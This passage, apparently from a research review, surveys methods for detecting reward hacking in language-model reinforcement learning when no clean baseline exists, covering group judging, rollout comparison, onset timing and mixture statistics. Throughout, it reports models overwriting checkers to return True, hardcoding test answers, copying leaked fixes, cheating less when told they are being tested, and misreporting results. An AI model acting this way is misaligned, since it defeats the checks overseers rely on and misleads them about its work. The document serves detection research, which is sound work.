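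Judges saw one, five or ten trajectories at a time, and 25%, 50% or 90% of the trajectories were honest. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% in the best group setting. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for gamed and honest trajectories, so 63% isn't the fraction of gamed trajectories that the judge caught. A coin flip would score about 50% on the benchmark as a whole, so by this measure GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on single trajectories and moderately better in that group setting.

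Comparison may have helped judges distinguish gamed trajectories from honest ones, lowered their threshold for flagging, or both. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 percentage points, when it judged trajectories in groups of ten instead of singly. When judging them singly, it had never flagged an honest trajectory but had missed most of the gamed ones. A judge like this may already rank trajectories well but have too high a threshold, which seeing ten at once could lower. AUC would separate these explanations because it measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold.

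The instructions also favour groups, because they describe the input as multiple trajectories and direct the judge to "identify outliers exhibiting reward hacking", which gives little help when there is only one. The outliers are the gamed trajectories when 90% of the group is honest, but the honest ones when only 25% is.

This may be part of why results got worse as the honest share fell. For every model tested, the judges' descriptions of the exploits they found became less accurate. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to gamed trajectories diluting the signal when a group contains many of them. Increasing the group from one trajectory to five brought most of the improvement in these descriptions, and increasing it to ten added little more.

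A developer could use this method without labelling anything, but it works best when most of the runs are honest, which a developer who has lost the clean baseline can't assume. The benchmark also differs from training because each trajectory is a separate invented scenario, so its groups mix unrelated tasks. Rollouts on a single task would be easier to compare but more likely to share the same exploit, so the method could work better or worse in training than on the benchmark.

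### Comparing attempts at the same task

Common reinforcement learning algorithms already sample several rollouts for each prompt, so these groups require no extra sampling. The simplest way to use them is to treat disagreement as suspicious. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) offers some support for this. Among rollouts with correct answers, those whose reasoning least resembled the rest of the group's contained more errors, especially internal contradictions. The paper's method gives extra reward to correct rollouts whose reasoning agrees with the others'.

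Rollouts with wrong answers can also resemble one another, so the method gives the bonus only to answers that a checker has verified. This protection fails when rollouts can exploit a flaw in the checker. Suppose six of eight rollouts exploit such a flaw and two solve the task honestly. All eight pass, but the six gamed rollouts agree with one another and the two honest ones look unusual. Rewarding agreement would then make the exploit spread faster.

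Disagreement between grades can be more informative than disagreement between solutions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company checked software tasks for Beam, an open-weight model whose reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts. The team examined groups of rollouts for failed submissions, suspicious passes, and inconsistent grades on identical or very similar patches (code changes).

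If two patches are nearly the same and only one passes, either the small difference between them explains the result or the grade depends on something outside the patch. For example, if the passing patch has an extra line that skips a test, a reviewer can find that line by comparing the two patches, without knowing the exploit in advance or having a clean model for comparison.

An exploit that works every time leaves no such trace, because all its copies receive the same grade. Reflection therefore combined the group checks with judges. When no rollout in a group succeeded, judges checked whether the task was difficult or had faulty requirements, environment or grading. When some succeeded, judges looked for gaps in the tests that the solutions had exploited, and for hidden tests that required something the task hadn't stated. Another judge examined individual submissions that passed, and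 any it classified as a successful hack received zero reward.

Inconsistent grades often have an innocent cause, too, such as flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) required the results on tasks with a reference solution to stay the same over eight reruns. This removes the worst cases, but a test that fails at random one time in ten will still pass all eight reruns 43% of the time. Reflection required three successful validation trials for its synthetic tasks, and the same test would pass all three 73% of the time. With millions of rollouts, even rare random failures will produce many mismatched grades. The Beam team presents the group checks as a way to diagnose faulty tasks and gives no accuracy figures for them.

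These checks need no clean run, and no human labels to start, but they do need several attempts at each task with varied results, and a judge or a person to work out what caused each mismatch.

### Comparing models and task versions

Groups can also come from different models, or from one model on different tasks. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that uses such groups to find exploits nobody has thought to look for. They give the example of agents on SWE-bench that looked up the official fix in a repository's history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called one lookup "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

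Hodoscope splits each transcript into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out file names and other details, so that the same move in two projects gets nearly the same summary. The tool converts the summaries into points on a flat map, with similar actions close together. It then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. If $f_k(x)$ is the density of group $k$ at point $x$ and there are $K$ groups, the tool colours the map by

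$$\Delta_k(x) = f_k(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} f_j(x).$$

In red areas, group $k$ is denser than the average of the other groups. A person clicks on points in these areas, reads the actions, and decides whether they are gaming.

Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 on this benchmark showed a distinctive cluster of lookups in the repository's history, where the benchmark's builders had left the original code. After the maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost 12 to 13 percentage points.

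This is probably the best evidence that a comparison group need not be clean. Several of the compared models appear to have used the same exploit, and MiniMax-M2.5 stood out because it used the exploit more. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other four models lost two each, so chance could account for some of the smaller drops.

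Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of gaming. Besides Commit0, they used two sets of transcripts. One came from GPT-5 on original and impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks. The other came from five models, including iQuest, whose evaluation had exposed later fixes.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | Impossible tasks | iQuest on SWE-bench |
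|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within one group, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups accounts for less of this reduction than the tool's design suggests, as the middle row shows. On two of the three tests, starting with the densest parts of the map for a single group worked about as well as comparing groups. Comparison made a large difference only for the impossible tasks, where gaming made up 1.1% of actions.

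These counts also begin after the reviewer has chosen the right group to inspect. A reviewer who did not know to examine MiniMax-M2.5 would have to look through several groups. Even so, the researchers found each exploit in under ten minutes and read at most 12 actions for each.

A person can then pass the discovery on to a judge. With six examples from Hodoscope in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini's AUC on the impossible tasks rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The same examples lowered the AUC of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini from 0.97 to 0.93, and its detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led it to focus on those exploits and overlook others.

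Hodoscope needs no labels in advance, but it needs a second group for comparison and a person who can recognise gaming on sight. If an exploit is equally common in every group, the colours that mark differences between groups fade. If it occurs in only one or two transcripts, it may never form a visible cluster. All three tests used evaluation transcripts, but checkpoints or random seeds from a training run could also serve as groups.

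*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small example from training. The researchers tracked readable features that a separate network extracted from the agents' behaviour. One feature corresponded to duplicate messages, which became more common late in training because each message earned a small reward. Another corresponded to duplicate diary entries, which increased at about the same time but earned nothing. Comparing early and late training would highlight both, and only someone who knew the reward function could tell that the duplicate messages were specification gaming and the duplicate diary entries were a side effect.

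### Comparing sibling models

Comparing sibling models, which share an architecture and original pretraining but differ in later training, can also help explain where gaming comes from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares the siblings DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, code optimisation and file reconstruction. The tasks had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers or a checker that did not open the model it was supposed to check.

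V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four types of task. The benchmark reports rates for V3 as low as 0.4% within a single type. But each type contributed at most 60 separately scored steps and some share of 35 longer chains, so a single exploit would put the rate above 1%. The rates by type therefore can't come from simple counts, and the overall gap between the models deserves more weight than those rates.

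Thaman points out that the whole later training pipeline differs between V3 and R1-Zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one ingredient, including reinforcement learning. V3's later training consisted mainly of supervised examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 had seen examples of how an assistant should behave. R1-Zero also writes out long reasoning before it acts, which gives it more opportunity to consider a shortcut. Either difference could contribute to the gap.

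Models from other companies show the same pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of cases and the reasoning model o3 in 11.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. These pairs make a company-specific explanation less likely. But the models in each pair are less closely related than true siblings, and may differ in size, data and general ability.

Rules written in advance, rather than the comparison between siblings, detected the exploits. The rules checked the logs for events such as reading a protected file or editing the checker. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but the rules could still have missed exploits in up to about 6% of such runs, ten times V3's measured rate. V3 looks much cleaner than R1-Zero on the exploits that the rules cover, but this is not enough to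 certify it as a clean baseline.

Comparing sibling models can reveal gaming even when both game, if they use different exploits. In the Countdown experiments, Khalifa and colleagues examined one model that had learned to game through reinforcement learning alone and another that had first been fine-tuned on data containing some gaming. The fine-tuned model always overwrote the checking function so that it returned "True", while the other changed the target number to one it could reach. Each exploit would stand out in a comparison of the two models. The models also differed in size, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the training method may not be the only reason their exploits differed.

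Comparing runs requires at least one more run. Some designs need several. For example, the simulator by Deng and colleagues learns from a few reference runs. A loophole-free twin also requires knowing which loophole to close. A developer who has kept transcripts from earlier models, other seeds or abandoned recipes needs little more than summaries of them and a reviewer's time to make a first comparison.

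## How often gaming is present when training starts

Using the start of training as the reference takes less compute than a second run, and it is reasonable if few of the starting responses are gamed or if someone can measure how many are. On tasks with honest solutions, most experiments that measured the share of gamed responses at the start found between almost none and about 5%. Exceptions include the TRACE score's code runs, in which gaming was present at the earliest checkpoints. The time before gaming spreads varies far more, from fewer than twenty steps in some runs to hundreds in others.

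### Runs that start with little gaming

Some of the best evidence for a usable early window comes from CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built by adding a known bonus to a judge's score. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on healthcare questions. In each run, a response earned an extra 0.5 for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain output format, a blessing, or self-praise. Gaming never took hold in two of the eight runs, the one that rewarded blessings in instruction following and the one that rewarded a format in healthcare.

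The researchers dated the onset in the other six by tracking two quantities. The first is the average gap between scores with and without the bonus, which is half the share of responses that have the feature, because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing. The second is the share of high-scoring responses that have the feature. Onset is the first step at which both smoothed quantities reach their thresholds. The table gives the most common result over the twelve pairs of thresholds.

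| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Healthcare | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Healthcare | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which healthcare run is which. These labels follow the one that matches its text.)

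The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany real success during the first 60 steps. Success means a score above 0.5 without the bonus. If $b_s$ and $b_f$ are the shares of successful and failed responses that have the feature, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{b_s/(1-b_s)}{b_f/(1-b_f)}.$$

Suppose 10% of failed responses contain self-praise. An odds ratio of 0.53 then means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. Training that favours success discourages such a feature, so the bonus takes longer to make it spread. It doesn't discourage a feature with a ratio near 1. Within each kind of task, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Six runs are too few to establish the cause, since the features may also differ in how often the model used them at the start. But if the pattern holds more generally, the exploits that spread earliest will be ones that often accompany good work,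 and a judge may find those hard to notice.

Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps for this calculation because they considered them free of gaming, but a few responses in each of the six runs were already being rewarded for the wrong thing. Each run's odds ratio is finite, which is possible only if some failed responses had the feature, and the feature earned a bonus. "Free of gaming" can therefore only mean that the share of such responses was below the thresholds. That may well be clean enough to calibrate a monitor, though in the healthcare run that rewarded blessings, onset came only eight steps after the window closed.

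In ordinary training, developers don't have a score that excludes the bonus, so the researchers also built an agent that looks for the onset of gaming using only training logs. It receives each response with its prompt, step, grading criteria and total score. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread rapidly. If no hypothesis survives these checks, the agent raises no alarm.

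The agent detected gaming in all six runs, and its errors in dating the onset added up to 120 steps. Of those, 82 came from the run that rewarded an output format. Gaming grew slowly in that run, so its onset is vague. The growth was probably slow because the format was hard to produce; Qwen3-4B managed it in only 66% of attempts even when told to use it. The agent put the onset at step 383, within the range given by the different thresholds. By comparison, two monitors that judged reasoning one step at a time each missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

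All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't measure false alarms. The agent also relies on comparing early and late responses, so it has the same weakness as other alarms that depend on change.

Other researchers have had trouble producing gaming at all. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI wrote roughly 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, each problem containing a hint about its loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the apparent rate of gaming grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the weak grader had missed.

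Model families can differ in how often they exploit the same loopholes. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of exploits and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of loopholes. Without being told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B gamed about 25% of these tasks, while Qwen 3 32B gamed fewer than 5%. When told to look, both succeeded on about 35%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits but differed in how often they used them unprompted, so an early training window that is safe for one family may not be safe for another.

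### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

The Countdown experiments support both sides. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them beforehand. Only two learned to game, and the other six got better at the actual puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't learned to game on the 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, about 190 of which were gamed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still almost never gamed at step zero, but its gaming rate was more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

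Removing the couple of hundred gamed examples before fine-tuning was enough to prevent the problem. Gaming stayed near zero when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. But finding those examples required Countdown's exact check of correctness.

The proportion of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, each fine-tuning set had 2,000 solutions, of which 100, 200 or 400 were gamed. Llama 3.2 3B ended up gaming about 80% of the time with all three sets, but reached that rate sooner with more gamed examples. The same model had stayed below 20% when about 190 gamed examples were spread over the much larger set. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 19% and 40% with 100 gamed examples, and between 45% and 52% with 200 or 400.

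Step zero was clean enough to serve as a reference even for models that went on to game almost every puzzle. But the end of one run is often the start of the next, and there the picture is worse. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python problems, after showing them up to three tests for each. A language model judged whether the solutions that passed those tests were gamed:

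| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The original 3% to 4% is uncertain, because a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of honest solutions would produce most of it. The later figures are too high for this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to overwrite the checking function on Countdown, but on HumanEval the models instead hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. If a developer started a new coding run from one of these models, many solutions would therefore already be gamed at step zero, and searching for the model's earlier exploit would not reveal this.

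Models can also pick up a tendency to game from text that discusses gaming without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They trained some on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others on invented documents that said it never games. They then gave the models tasks that invited gaming, such as drawing up a list of donors that would be scored only on its length and the donors' wealth.

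In the largest model, the gaming rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first kind of document and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after the second. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% after the second. In each of two smaller models, one of the two kinds had no effect. The criteria for gaming were loose (one was overly complex or pretentious language), so some of the original 4% to 5% may be harmless. On a task where models could overwrite a test function, they tried to do so less than 0.1% of the time, even after the documents about gaming.

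Realistic further training, of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, removed most of the effect and brought test overwriting back to about zero. In an additional experiment, models trained on the documents about gaming showed little sign of pursuing reward after further training. But once in a simple environment that encouraged gaming, they reasoned about maximising reward much more often than models that had not been trained on the documents. As in the Countdown experiments, a low rate of gaming at the start did not show what the model had already learned.

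MacDiarmid and co-authors (2025) also taught models about exploits before reinforcement learning. In Khalifa and colleagues' account of the results, Claude models that learned to game coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes similar runs outside a company's own training. In some, the models learned to game while their written reasoning described an honest attempt, so a count of openly discussed exploits would have been too low. Because the researchers primed these models on purpose, the experiments can show how a primed model develops, but not how many ordinary models start out primed.

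### Gaming rates of released models

Developers sometimes publish gaming rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged gaming. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate was 13.3% with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a discouraging one, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

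Gaming rates on impossible tasks don't measure how common gaming is when training starts, but they make it hard to assume that a released model can't already game at that point.

An outside test of newer models suggests that a developer could also mistake a model for clean by sampling only environments where it rarely cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick study, described there as tentative, that ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of environments that tempt a model to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of rollouts on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the cheating came from two environments, and the rate in most of the others was about zero.

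peralice then added one line to the prompt of an environment in which Fable 5.2 cheated, stating that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A starting share measured in a setting that looks like a test may therefore be several times too low. The cheating was also easy to overlook. Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its own code used, and peralice at first took the grader's flags for false alarms.

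### Starting share and time to onset

If a higher starting share always led to an earlier onset, a developer could measure the share once and know how long the early checkpoints would stay usable. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers some support for this relationship between starting share and onset. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. It then compared how often the word appeared before training with how long it took to appear in half of the stories.

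| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is safe, however rare, because rarity only delays it. The figures for the rarest words are rough, though. Every percentage in the middle column is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in one of them. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

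Other experiments in the same series changed the task but not the secret reward. The model had to follow formatting rules, and the secretly rewarded word was "silver". When a response earned task reward only if it satisfied every rule, half of the responses contained the word by step 38. When the model earned partial credit for each of seven rules, this took until step 77. If the model can still improve at the task, the task reward also influences training and slows the spread of the exploit, so the exploit spreads faster when the task is too hard or too easy.

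A simplified calculation shows how the starting share and the speed of growth combine. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of gaming by a constant $k$. If the starting share is $g_0$, the number of steps until half of the responses are gamed is

$$t = \frac{\ln\big((1-g_0)/g_0\big)}{\ln k}.$$

With a starting share of 1% and $k = 1.1$, gaming takes 48 steps to reach half. With a starting share of 0.1% and $k = 1.2$, it takes only 38, despite starting at a tenth of the share. For a given $k$, doubling a small starting share saves a fixed number of steps, whereas changing $k$ scales the whole delay.

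*SimHack* found such reversals in real training. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks, with two Qwen3 models and two loopholes. The runs followed 33 recipes, which differed in the model, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts for each problem, and the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). When onset was defined as the point where half of all rollouts used the exploit, a model that started with a higher share of such rollouts sometimes took much longer to reach it. Onset also depended on the recipe, even when runs started from the same model. More rollouts for each problem made onset earlier, probably because they made the model more likely to find the exploit by chance. Putting easy problems first also made onset earlier.

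The researchers therefore built a simulator that predicts the onset from the whole recipe. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout is correct, gamed or neither. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes $B_t$ from these probabilities and updates the table of probabilities $S_t$ by a rule of roughly this form:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

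The $\alpha$ term scales each probability up or down, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The $\beta$ term adds to probabilities that may be close to zero, so gaming on one problem can spread to problems where the model has never tried it. The simulator learns both terms from a few real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of gaming for eight new recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. The error in the median onset averaged 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. One recipe had an error of exactly zero with both methods, probably because gaming never reached half before training ended. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error rises only to 12.9%. When the researchers used the simulator to choose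 the order of the problems, onset in real training came 96.6% later on average than with the comparison orders.

SimHack can extend a working detector to future runs, but it can't replace the detector, because every rollout in the reference runs needs a label. A developer without a clean baseline would therefore have trouble using it. Deng and colleagues took their labels from complete test suites that the models could not alter. For the loophole that lets a model write its own tests, they also checked whether those tests accepted a placeholder that always returns 0 or rejected a known correct solution. They needed the same labels to estimate the starting probabilities, which took 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, or about a million in all.

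The starting share also depends on which behaviour counts as gaming. Deng and colleagues' second loophole rewarded programs that passed only the examples in the prompt. At the start, most such programs were just wrong and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate training. Counting all of these programs as gaming would have given a high starting share, made up mainly of behaviour that did not spread.

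### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer samples $n$ responses from the starting model, inspects them and finds no gaming. If the true gaming share is $p$ and the responses are independent, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean rollouts, the developer can exclude gaming shares above about 1% at 95% confidence.

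This is probably enough for setting a threshold, because a monitor that allows 5% of baseline scores above its threshold is hardly affected if 1% of the baseline is gamed. But this is nowhere near enough to predict that gaming won't emerge. In an earlier version of the test-overwriting environment, the exploit took over from a starting rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a sample of 300 has a 76% chance of containing no attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.09% takes about 3,300 clean rollouts, and training draws far more than that. At 256 rollouts a step, the usual number in the SimHack runs, an exploit this rare turns up about once every four steps, and each success makes it slightly more common.

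The rule also requires the inspection to catch every gamed response. If a judge catches only 60% of them, 300 responses without a flag rule out shares above 1.7% instead of 1%. The responses must also be independent, and rollouts on the same task aren't. Suppose the 300 rollouts are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and 5% of all tasks have a loophole that the model always exploits. The chance that none of the 30 tasks has the loophole is then 21%. Three hundred different tasks would be a much better sample, and Fable 5.2's uneven record suggests that the difference matters in practice.

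When an exploit is too rare to sample directly, researchers can try to provoke it and then correct for having done so. In a later project, EleutherAI tested this idea, known as importance sampling, while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on exploits. The researchers made a second copy of the model, the donor, and trained it to produce exploits without any reasoning. They then let the donor reason, took the first words of its reasoning, and had the original model continue from there. If $E_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimated natural rate over $m$ attempts is

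$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the donor would write the opening $y_i$. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, and the original model would write it once in a million. Each exploit that follows then counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with the rates it observed by sampling the model many times without any help:

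| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At checkpoints 1 and 15, the estimates were about 100,000 times too low. Later they came close to the truth but sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a rate. The early estimates missed most of the gaming because the donor's openings were about exploiting the grader, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with only 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

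Finding no exploits in direct samples early in training doesn't rule out frequent gaming later. At the first checkpoint, the researchers found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. For four of the more complicated kinds of exploit, they found none before checkpoint 25, in about 4,000 attempts per checkpoint (64 on each of 62 tasks). That is enough to exclude rates above 0.08%. By the last checkpoint, the model used these exploits in 44% of attempts. It had been fine-tuned on other exploits in the meantime, so ordinary training might not produce such a steep rise.

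The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used this to predict, with an AUC of 1.00, whether the model would eventually use the exploit in more than 10% of attempts. EleutherAI considers the test too easy, since eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, and none of the training was reinforcement learning. A rising estimate may still be a good reason to sample more heavily, but a low estimate is not evidence that the starting model is clean.

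## How much gaming a comparison can tolerate

A developer can rarely show that a starting model is clean, so most comparisons use a baseline with an unknown amount of gaming. How much gaming a comparison can tolerate depends on its type. Methods that look for unusual responses within one sample generally need gamed responses to be a minority, and many work well only when that minority is small. A detector that contrasts two samples can work even when most responses in both are gamed, as long as one sample has a larger share of gamed responses than the other.

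Statisticians describe such samples with a mixture model. Let $G$ be the distribution of honest responses, meaning how common each kind of response is among them, and let $H$ be the same for gamed responses. If $e$ is the gaming share, the sample has the distribution

$$F = (1-e)G + eH.$$

### What a single sample can determine

Sampling from one run reveals $F$, but not $e$, $G$ or $H$ separately. Suppose a monitor sorts programs by length and finds that 20% are short, 30% medium and 50% long. Each row of the table fits these figures exactly.

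| Gaming share | Honest programs: short / medium / long | Gamed programs: short / medium / long |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% / 30% / 50% | none |
| 20% | 0% / 37.5% / 62.5% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 40% / 60% / 0% |
| 100% | none | 20% / 30% / 50% |

A larger sample doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same proportions. Measuring more features leaves the same ambiguity. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a related limit. One unlabelled sample isn't enough to estimate an arbitrary classifier's average error without bias, but two samples that contain the classes in different proportions are.

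Knowing what gaming looks like isn't enough to determine $e$ either. Suppose the developer knows $H$ from a large collection of gamed responses, such as passes on tasks that no honest solution can pass. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) point out in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that some of the responses that look gamed could still be honest. If 30% of a sample is gamed, the data would fit equally well if only 10% were gamed and 22% of the honest responses looked exactly like gamed ones.

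The assumption that rules out the second explanation is called irreducibility. It requires that $G$ contain no hidden portion distributed like $H$. The simplest way to satisfy it is for gamed responses to include some behaviour that honest ones never show. The gaming share is then

$$e = \min_x \frac{f(x)}{h(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ and $h(x)$ are how common a kind of response $x$ is in the sample and among gamed responses. If 40% of known gamed responses redefine the test function, no honest response does, and 12% of the sample does, the gaming share is 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

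If honest responses sometimes do the same thing, the formula overestimates the share of gaming. Suppose 5% of honest responses redefine the function for innocent reasons. The behaviour then appears in 15.5% of the sample, and the estimate rises to 39%. In general, the formula gives what *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) calls the maximal proportion, the largest share of $H$ consistent with the data. This upper limit is still useful for deciding whether a baseline is clean enough, but it covers only gaming that resembles the collection, so an exploit missing from the collection would count as honest.

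Whether gaming satisfies the assumption depends on the exploit and on what the monitor measures. In the Countdown environment, an honest solution would not need to make the checking function always return "True". Copying a leaked answer is harder to detect, because the model may write the same text as one that solved the problem. Training against a detector can also remove the behaviour it relies on, so an assumption that holds at step 50 may fail by step 500.

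Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that developers can't generally check irreducibility from unlabelled samples, and they propose an assumption that is easier to test. If two features, such as heavy commenting and finishing in few steps, are independent within both honest and gamed responses but more common in gamed ones, they will occur together in a mixed sample more often than chance predicts. Given two runs with different gaming shares, one can subtract a multiple of one distribution from a multiple of the other until the features are independent, which leaves the distribution of a single group. With gaming shares of 60% and 20%, for example, one and a half times the second distribution minus half the first is exactly the distribution of honest responses.

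The developer can then check on fresh responses that the link is gone. Kanamori and colleagues tested the method on blood cell measurements, among other data. The method may be harder to apply to coding agents, because task difficulty affects many features at once and would link them even among honest responses.

### Two samples with different gaming shares

Suppose run A has gaming share $a$ and run B has a smaller share $b$. Suppose also that honest responses have the same distribution in both runs, and that gamed responses do too. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict which run a response came from, without labelling any response as gamed. With enough data, this classifier ranks responses just as an ideal gaming detector would. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for contaminated labels. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) independently reached an equivalent result in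 *Classification without labels*, while looking for a way to distinguish two kinds of particle jet without relying on simulations.

The proof is short. Let $L$ be how many times more common a response is among gamed responses than among honest ones. An ideal gaming detector ranks responses by $L$, while an ideal classifier of runs ranks them by

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{aL + (1-a)}{bL + (1-b)},$$

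which is how many times more common the response is in run A than in run B. The derivative of this ratio with respect to $L$ is $(a-b)/(bL+1-b)^2$. It is positive whenever $a > b$, so the two rankings agree.

Contamination does make the classifier look worse than it is. To see by how much, draw one response from each run and suppose the detector's true AUC is $T$. With probability $a(1-b)$, run A's response is gamed and run B's is honest, and run A's scores higher with probability $T$. With probability $(1-a)b$ it is the other way round, and run A's scores higher with probability $1-T$. Otherwise both are of the same kind, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

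$$\text{observed AUC} - \tfrac12 = (a-b)\left(T - \tfrac12\right).$$

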